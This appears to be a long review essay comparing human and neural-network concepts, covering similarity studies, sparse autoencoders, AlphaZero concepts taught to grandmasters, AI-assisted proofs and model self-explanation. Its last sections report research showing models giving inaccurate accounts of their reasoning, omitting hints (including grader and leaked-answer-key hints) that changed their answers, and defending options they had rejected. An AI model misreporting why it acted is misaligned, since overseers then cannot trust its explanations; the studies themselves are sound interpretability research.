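| Two of one kind, one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks did best when they only had to notice that one thing was of a different kind. They did worst when all three things were of different kinds. In such a case, a person might group a lizard with a dog because both are alive. In one network, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

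The last column is important because people don't fully agree with each other either. They agreed only 62% of the time about three different kinds of thing, so a network that matched the majority 57% of the time was not far behind. Languages differ too. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English has one. We should compare the gap between people and a network with the gaps between people, rather than with perfect agreement.

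Muttenthaler and colleagues narrowed the gap by training. They adjusted one network to imitate human choices, used it to label a much larger set of pictures, and trained the other networks on those labels. In the retrained networks, lizards moved closer to other animals. The networks also got better at learning a new category from a single example, improving in 32 of 40 tests. So some human ways of grouping things are useful to a network even though its original training didn't produce them. Learning language as well as images hadn't closed the gap for two newer models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did about as well as the better image networks had before this extra training, or slightly better.

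People and networks may also differ in how much detail they discard. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how they trade off compression against meaning. Someone who hears about a brown Labrador barking beside a playground may remember only a frightening dog near some children. That memory is easier to store and to apply to other dogs, but it lacks the details needed to identify a lost Labrador. A network that makes this trade-off differently will form different categories even if it starts with the same information. The paper describes its measures of the trade-off as only a proxy that leaves out much of human abstraction and reasoning.

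### When the answer depends on how one asks

A person who thinks cats are like tigers will probably show it whether they are rating pairs, listing features or picking the odd one out. An early test of language models, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), found that a model's answers were less consistent across tasks than people's. The similarities implied by the model's feature lists accounted for 78% to 89% of the variation in people's similarities, depending on how the researchers questioned the people. The similarities it gave when rating pairs accounted for only 14% to 51%. A researcher who used only one of these methods could have concluded that the model's concepts were much like ours or quite different, depending on the method.

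A model's concepts can look more human when researchers judge them by its choices than by its activations. For Qwen2-VL, a model that takes in text and images, Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between its odd-one-out choices and people's, but 0.42 when they worked out the similarities from its activations. For Llama 3.1, which takes in only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Qwen2-VL may be able to predict how people would answer without organising its own activations that way, or the researchers may have looked at activations that have little effect on its choices.

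### Patterns that mean nothing to people

The panda that a network classifies as a gibbon is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. Freiesleben describes 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that networks learn some patterns, such as certain textures, that predict what is in a picture but that people don't use, so such errors may not be simple malfunctions.

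Suppose that nearly every picture of a cat in a large collection contains a faint texture that hardly any picture of a dog has. A network that learns to recognise the texture will do well on new pictures of the same sort. If someone adds the texture to a picture of a dog, the network will classify it as a cat. This looks absurd to a person, but the network has applied a rule that usually works. Freiesleben mentions another well-known error, in which a network told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. People understand that error more easily because they can see the snow.

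According to Freiesleben, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argued that studying predictive patterns unknown to people could help with the old question of which categories are natural kinds. Natural kinds, such as the chemical elements, are categories that exist whatever people's purposes are. Some of the patterns might be real features of the world that people have overlooked, and others might come from the way a particular collection of pictures was made. One way to tell would be to check whether a pattern still predicts anything in pictures from other cameras and places.

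Quine believed that people have an inborn ability to see which things are alike and so to find natural kinds. Freiesleben argues that if networks arrived at the same kinds just by learning to predict, people might have acquired them that way too.

People may be able to see part of what a network responds to in these altered pictures, particularly if the alteration affects something like a shape or an object and not just a fine pattern of pixels. *MAME*, a study of how people and networks perceive images, cites evidence that when researchers alter a picture to change the activations in a network's later layers, people can also see the picture shift towards a different category. But the study's own experiments suggest that people and networks process simpler features differently.

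Networks also often misclassify certain unaltered photographs that people usually get right. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training on human-like choices improved every network they tested on such photographs, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of the errors may therefore have come from how the networks had grouped things, which training can change. Hewitt and colleagues nevertheless expect adversarial examples to persist, and see them as a reason to doubt that larger models will come to share all our concepts.

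### Finding only what one can name

Most of this evidence comes from methods that start with human categories. Researchers train a probe, a small program that looks for a property in a network's activations, on examples that someone has already labelled. Network Dissection compares a network's units with a fixed list of objects, materials and colours. Other methods start from a written description of a trait, such as flattery, and look for activations that occur with it. Networks could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts, which Pierucci and colleagues compare to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we have seen no aliens. Perhaps researchers find familiar concepts because they have mostly looked for those.

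The objection applies to the odd-one-out studies too, though less obviously. The program finds the dimensions itself, but people have names for all 1,854 objects. If a network distinguished sharply between two sorts of spoon that look the same to us, the studies would miss it, because they include only one picture labelled "spoon".

Researchers don't always find the human concepts they look for. Du and colleagues, for example, found no matches for people's colour dimensions. They also ran their method on random numbers in place of a network's activations, and no one could make sense of the resulting dimensions. So people can't find a plausible label for just anything, and the concepts researchers do find are evidence that human and machine concepts overlap.

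Du and colleagues also counted the dimensions that a single label couldn't clearly explain, and found 4 out of 66 for people, 6 for ChatGPT and 9 for Gemini. We would expect a bigger difference if the models mostly used distinctions that people couldn't grasp, but these dimensions reflect only how the models sort everyday objects. The labelling objection is strongest as a warning against using such figures to estimate how much of a whole network people could understand. Finding some familiar concepts in a network doesn't show what share of it they make up.

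### Starting without labels

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to find a network's concepts without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that learns to rebuild a network's activations by adding together patterns from a long list. Researchers call these patterns features. During training, the program adjusts the features and their strengths to make this quantity as small as possible:

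|*z* − *ẑ*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

Here *z* is the network's list of activations, *ẑ* is the rebuilt version, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the strengths of the features, which cannot be negative. The first part penalises errors. The second part, which counts for more when *λ* is larger, pushes the program to use only a few features at a time.

That push is needed because a network can store more features than it has units, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a network has two units and three features, and that a feature at strength 1 produces these activations:

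| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 0 |
| Feature B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feature C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the units read −1 and 1.74, feature B at strength 2 accounts for them exactly. So does a combination of A at strength 1, B at 3 and C at 1, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. The sparse autoencoder will output B alone, because the strengths then add up to 2 instead of 5. This answer relies on the network using few features at once, so it is wrong if the network was using all three.

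The method therefore assumes that a network's activations are sums of separate features, only a few of which are active at any time. This assumption suits some representations better than others. Pierucci and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle to calculate, much as the small network did when it added on a clock. A list of separate features might include one for Monday and one for Tuesday without showing that Sunday leads back to Monday.

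Sparse autoencoders have found many features that people can recognise and others that they struggle to interpret, but neither result settles how far a network's concepts differ from ours. Researchers often judge the method by whether people can label what it finds, so human categories still influence which features count as successes. A feature without a clear label might be a distinction people don't make or a by-product of the method. In experiments on artificial languages, Menon and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how they trained the autoencoder. Some of the well-labelled features they found had little effect on what the network did, so even a feature with a clear label may not be a concept the network uses.

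A newer method measures how much of a network's activity can be put into words. Pierucci and colleagues describe a natural language autoencoder, which turns a set of activations into a written description and then tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the description preserved more information. If the reconstruction is poor, the network may be using distinctions that are hard to put into words, or the program may just be bad at describing the activations. A good reconstruction isn't conclusive either, because the program that reads the description may interpret words in ways no person would, as Gemma and Gemini did when they treated "lack" as a request for a short answer.

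## Have people learned concepts from machines?

People learn many things from examples, as chess players do when they solve puzzles, so they may be able to learn from a network even when nobody can put its concepts into words. Chess programs have been stronger than any person for decades, so they may contain knowledge about the game that people lack and that an explanation could transfer to them.

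Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this idea in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first posted in 2023). They searched AlphaZero for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

### Finding a concept without a name

AlphaZero's network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and its search uses those estimates to play out possible continuations. The search ends with one line of play that AlphaZero rates best and many that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if a concept led AlphaZero to prefer the best line, some pattern of activations should be stronger along that line than along the others.

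They therefore looked for a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer, that gives the best line a higher total after every move. Suppose a layer has only three units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best line, after move 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Worse line, after move 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Best line, after move 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Worse line, after move 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

A weight of 1 for unit A and 0 for the others works, because A is more active on the best line after both moves. Units B and C each fail after one of them. The layers that Schut and colleagues searched had 16,384 units, so a great many lists of weights could work, and they had a computer find the smallest:

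min over *v*:  |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …  such that  *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ  after every move *t*

Here *v* is the list of weights, and *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the lists of activations on the best line and on a worse one. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Favoring small weights pushes most of them to zero, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

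The search used no human labels, so the complaint that researchers find only what they can already name largely does not apply. Schut and colleagues also focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because they thought new concepts were likely there. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% of the points in a match. The differences between them had probably appeared late in training.

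To choose which layers to study, the researchers fed AlphaZero 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent patterns in the activations. A pattern that is the sum of two others doesn't count as independent. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In another, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The differences are fairly small, about 5% and 3.5%, but they suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something the grandmasters' games lacked.

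Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a related pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. That might mean the deeper layers use unfamiliar concepts, or only that they discard information the network no longer needs to pick a move.

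### Deciding which concepts to teach

The search produced many candidate concepts. Some were ideas chess players already had, and others fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

The researchers first checked whether another program could learn the concept. For each candidate, they collected positions that illustrated it. The student was a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, which could play chess but chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to see how much it would improve from any good teaching. With a useful concept, the student learned much faster from the chosen examples than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that AlphaZero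 had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training to reach. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from human games and another from AlphaZero's, and measured how well each set could rebuild the concept's weights:

novelty = error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns

Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and each set contains one pattern: (1, 0) from human games and (0.6, 0.8) from AlphaZero's. Three times the human pattern is (3, 0), the closest it can get, with a squared error of 16. Five times AlphaZero's pattern is exactly (3, 4), so the novelty score is 16. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a smaller error for every number of patterns they allowed from each set. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so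 about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both.

The novelty score compares games, though, and a grandmaster may know an idea without playing it, because some plans are too risky to try against a human opponent under time pressure. Schut and colleagues mention a similar difference, which is that people play to beat a particular opponent, whereas AlphaZero's training rewarded the best play against anyone.

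### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held a world championship title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts in three phases. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

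| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores went up on eight, stayed the same on three and went down on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which measures how far chance might have moved it. That looks too small, because the usual calculation gives at least 0.32 for this mix of gains and losses. Even so, chance alone would not often produce a gain this large.

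In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where it tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. A few moves later White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stands better after this exchange because the pawn has advanced, and would be losing if it were still on its original square.

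In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to push a pawn from in front of its own king. The grandmaster called this plan useful but "not natural". He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term, but they avoided needing one by teaching with examples.

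Chess players already knew the individual ideas, such as exposed kings and queen sacrifices. The researchers think the novelty lay mostly in how AlphaZero combined these ideas and where it used them. The physics undergraduates who sorted problems by appearance had a similar gap between knowing ideas and knowing where to use them.

It is less certain that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. They may have improved simply because seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions led them to look for quieter and stranger moves, as it might with anyone. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think that players this experienced look for such moves anyway. The researchers could have tested it as they had with the student program, by showing some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games in the second phase. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the lesson's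 benefit came from the concepts.

### What share of machine concepts people could learn

The study is good evidence that people can learn something from the inside of a network that no person put there. It doesn't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers chose the ones people were most likely to learn. The method could find only concepts that a weighted sum of activations can express. The first filter then kept concepts that a network closely related to AlphaZero could learn from a few examples, and the people taught these concepts were among the few in the world best prepared to understand them.

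It would also be wrong to conclude that people couldn't learn the other 98%, since many candidates failed because they were familiar or useless. Nobody improved on five of the concepts, but this is weak evidence that people can't learn them, because each player had only four new puzzles per concept and limited time to study. To estimate the share of concepts people can learn, researchers would have to take a random sample of those AlphaZero relies on and try to teach all of them, including those the student program couldn't learn.

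### Go after AlphaGo

The chess study had four participants, whereas the evidence from Go covers a whole profession. Soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, programs of similar strength became available to everyone. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have made. If the estimates were 52% and 55%, the player's move was three percentage points worse than the program's.

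Professional Go players began to make clearly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

The timing suggests that players needed to use a program themselves, not just watch one play. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found little change in the quality of play until a free program appeared in early 2017, after which it rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved most. The review also describes an earlier study in which Shin's group found that professionals serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to such a program, didn't improve significantly, while their peers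 did. Players without a program could replay AlphaGo's games but couldn't use it to check what would have happened after a different move.

Better moves could still come from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may copy the program's solutions and keep using them. A move that is new to the records may be one the player recently saw a program choose. According to Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin's group argues that the programs have also improved players' reasoning.

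Beheim found a much smaller effect on openings. He examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and measured how much the mix of first and second moves changed from one year to the next. The change peaked sharply in 2018 and then returned to its earlier level. Players may have kept their new openings, since a lasting fashion also produces little change from year to year. But when he mapped the first 50 moves, he found no new families of openings after AlphaGo, whereas several had appeared in the early twentieth century. Players can still get better by making better choices within the families they know.

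Professionals therefore probably memorised some of what they learned and understood some of it, and game records can't easily separate the two. A fairer test would use positions that no program had analysed for the player, as the grandmasters' last set of puzzles did.

### What a network knows and how it works

A grandmaster who learns AlphaZero's plan has learned about chess, not about AlphaZero. The researchers who traced the curve detectors learned how a network recognises curves, but presumably nothing new about curves. Even Schut and colleagues, who used AlphaZero's activations to find the concepts, didn't trace how the network computes them.

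In science, the two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks when scientists who use a network to predict something also understand why it happens. His example is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers used hardly any knowledge of how weather works. Suppose the networks correctly predict a cold night. Beisbart says that a scientist understands why the night is cold only if five conditions hold:

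- There is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the cold night, contains something like a law or a cause, and leaves out irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- The scientist accepts it.
- The scientist can use it, for example to infer what would have happened if the evening had been cloudy.
- The scientist has good reason to accept it.

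The network does supply an argument of a sort. This evening's measurements were such and such, the atmosphere behaves as the network's calculation implies, and so the night will be cold. A record of accurate forecasts is a reason to believe the second step, but that step includes no law or cause. A conventional weather model contains equations for the flow of air because its programmers put them there. The network might contain something equivalent, but a scientist who has only trained and run it can't tell. Beisbart considers this the main obstacle, because nobody can accept or use an explanation without knowing what it is. He compares the scientist to someone who doesn't know where the party is but trusts that Berta does.

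Beisbart considers one apparent exception. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and showed that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built the network around pairs of bodies and the forces between them, and had assumed two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

The grandmasters seem to have done better than the weather scientist without knowing any more about the network. This was possible because AlphaZero's continuations show the consequences of a move, and the grandmasters could supply the reasons themselves, such as why an exposed king matters. A forecast gives a meteorologist a temperature but no chain of consequences to follow. Beisbart also allows for this kind of contribution, since scientists can use a network's results as clues in a wider investigation and arrive at their own explanation.

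### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is complete, but nobody can yet follow it. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected number (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He explained that he didn't publish a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

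The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several separate programs checked the proof.

Beisbart wrote about phenomena such as the weather, but his conditions are also useful here. The proof is correct, and mathematicians accept it with about as good a reason as anyone has ever had for accepting a proof, but they mostly can't use it yet. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine wrote on the day of the release that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling its ideas would take years.

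They do understand some of it. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and other mathematicians have begun to discuss what its new ideas might make possible. The proof has also become much shorter. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that his computer checks confirmed a 76,000-line version, posted five days after the original. Much of the original was evidently unnecessary, which matters because Beisbart requires an explanation to leave out what is irrelevant. But people still have to find the main ideas in those 76,000 lines.

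A short result can be just as unhelpful. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, roughly the claim that if certain formulas can be undone near every point, they can be undone everywhere. They did it with one counterexample, which mathematicians could check without understanding why the conjecture fails. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who imagined Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that said cancer can be cured. "You want to learn something from the answer," he said.

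### When people find a simpler proof

People made sense of another AI result much sooner. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the task is to answer *n* yes-or-no questions to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the answers. There are 2*ⁿ* possible sets of answers. The hypothesis was that in the worst case any method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially, like 2 raised to some fixed fraction of *n*. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that this is false, because there is a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the exponent were √*n*, for instance, a puzzle with 10,000 questions would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is still impractical but far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

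Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simplifying a proof usually requires seeing which parts are essential. The philosopher Alison Hills, whom Beisbart discusses, counts restating an explanation in one's own words among the abilities required for understanding. The simpler proofs would be weaker evidence that the researchers understood the original if they had AI do the simplifying, but the proofs would still help readers.

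One likely reason for the difference is that the refutation is largely a method for solving a puzzle, which a computer scientist can follow step by step and try on small cases. The Riemann proof depends on half a century of theory that few people know in full. Neither case required anyone to find out how the AI had arrived at its argument, because mathematicians can study a written proof without looking at the network's activations.

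Mathematicians disagree about how much they stand to lose. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Fields Medalist Akshay Venkatesh fears his colleagues could lose direct experience of mathematical understanding. Terence Tao, also a Fields Medalist, is more excited about what AI will let them do. Kevin Buzzard, whose four questions the Lean community used to check the Riemann proof, thinks understanding comes down to knowing what to ask, according to Fortune (2026). By that standard, mathematicians will understand the proof when it lets them ask good questions they couldn't have asked before.

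STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The video should expose authors who can't follow their own paper, but someone can rehearse a talk about a proof they only half understand. Hills also expects a person who understands something to work out what would follow if the facts were slightly different. A reviewer could test that by asking the author which step would fail if an assumption changed.

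## Can a network explain itself?

When people explain what they did, we usually assume that they know their own reasons. If the tenant says she called a plumber because the bedroom was freezing, we don't normally ask her for evidence. A chatbot will also give reasons for its answers when asked. Its explanation may describe what produced the answer, as we assume the tenant's explains her call, or it may be a guess, like that of a neighbour who saw the plumber's van outside.

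### How well people know their own reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't directly observe the mental processes behind their judgements and actions. When asked why they did something, people may work out an answer from the situation and from general beliefs about why people do such things, much as an observer would. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses this argument and several later studies.

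Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, then asked the participants to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had just rejected. The team later compared the wording of these explanations with the wording of explanations for real choices and found few systematic differences.

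Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared what individuals reported with effects measured across groups. Suppose 40 out of 100 shoppers buy a soap when it is on the left of the shelf, and 60 out of 100 when it is on the right. The position seems to make a difference to about 20 in every 100 shoppers. If all 100 deny that it affected their choice, about 80 may be right, but we don't know which ones.

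People don't invent everything they say about themselves. Using a brain-computer interface, Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) found that people's reports of their choices drew on both internal evidence and misleading feedback, and that the feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished between people reporting what they were thinking during a task and explaining why they acted as they did. A chess player may remember that she considered a bishop move but be wrong about why she rejected it.

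### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can check a language model's account of itself by tracing the steps inside it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had correctly added 36 and 59, and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

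When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it is a good explanation of why the sum is 95. But when the researchers traced how the model reached its answer in that conversation, they found the same parallel steps as before.

They also tested whether the last-digit feature did what they thought it did. The feature was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as their account implied.

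According to the researchers, the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until it got sums right, by whatever method worked. It learned to explain sums by imitating texts in which people describe how they add. Nothing ensured that its explanation would match its method. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in a similar way, although someone who describes carrying the 1 has often done it.

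Other models may also add in ways that few people would describe. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has a general-purpose addition module that uses circular representations of numbers. Its method resembles that of the network that added on a clock.

### Hints that models don't mention

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is more like thinking aloud than explaining afterwards and so might be more faithful. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% (Chen and colleagues, 2025, cited in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

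Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer suggested by a written hint. Young then used another model to judge whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged relying on the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
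|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

This design largely avoids Smith and Miller's objection. Unlike a person, a model can answer the same question twice with no memory of the first time, so researchers can see which individual answers a hint changed.

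Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed their answers. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to their size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far more than in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests this may be because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Judging the same cases differently gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The exact percentages therefore mean little on their own, but under every method the models left out a substantial share of these hints.

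Users who read only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. These models had often written down the real cause and then left it out of the answer. This differs from the addition case, where Claude wrongly said it carried the 1, apparently because it had no access to its real method.

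*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. People's explanations are selective too, as Miller found. The professor's opinion might also lead a model to an argument for the new answer, and that argument might be the main reason it chooses that answer. But if a user asks why the model chose B when it would otherwise have chosen C, the hint is the cause they want to know about.

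### Planting a concept

A model's description of itself might be accurate only because people often say similar things. To test this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and checked whether the model's reports about its own state changed. In some circumstances, models reported that something had been added and correctly named the concept. They could also, to some extent, recall their earlier internal representations and distinguish them from the text they had received. So some of a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state.

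Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model can report. They developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's current activations make it more likely to use, either immediately or later on. For each layer, they calculate how a slight change in each activation would affect the model's score for every word in its vocabulary. The effects vary from text to text, so they average them over 1,000 texts. Leaving aside some rescaling, a word's score is then

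score = *a*₁*z*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂ + …

where *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the activations, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are their average effects on that word. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of 3 and 1. If their average effects are 2 and 0 for "soccer" and 0.5 and 1 for "rugby", then "soccer" scores 6 and "rugby" scores 2.5. Researchers read the words with the highest scores.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared near the top of the list just before the model answered "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with an equally strong one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

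They also repeated a version of Lindsey's test. They added the pattern for "lightning" while the model was processing the question, and it later reported detecting lightning. When they added no pattern but started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model was most likely to name "elephant". That word had already been among the top words while the model was processing the question, so the answer may not be the invention it appears to be.

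### What a model uses but can't report

Most of a concept's pattern seems to play little part in such reports. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's pattern in two, with one part made up of a few of the lens's word patterns and the other containing the rest. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variation. But when they used it to swap one concept for another, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they used the other part at the same strength.

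The remainder can still affect what a model does. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Whatever determined the language it wrote in was separate from what it used to answer questions about the language.

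Asking a model a question can also change what it has to report. In another experiment, the model predicted the next word of a passage written in the past tense. It used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens's list. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events in the passage took place. So a model asked afterwards why it chose a verb may work out the reason from the text, as any reader could, instead of reporting the step that produced the verb.

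Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the one with the swapped photographs. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. Then they asked again but started its reply with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, Claude argued for that option. Unlike the people who missed the swap, it showed some internal sign of the mismatch, because "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens's list just after the rejected option. When the researchers started its reply with a factual error instead, it usually corrected itself or stopped.

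### Turning activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens produces a list of words, whereas natural language autoencoders produce a description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of a model. The first copy describes the activations at one point in a text in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Anthropic says it uses this arrangement because nobody knows what the activations really encode, so researchers can't check the description directly.

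Training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the activations accurately, which researchers measure as

score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have helped researchers explain some strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, as if the user were not really an English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

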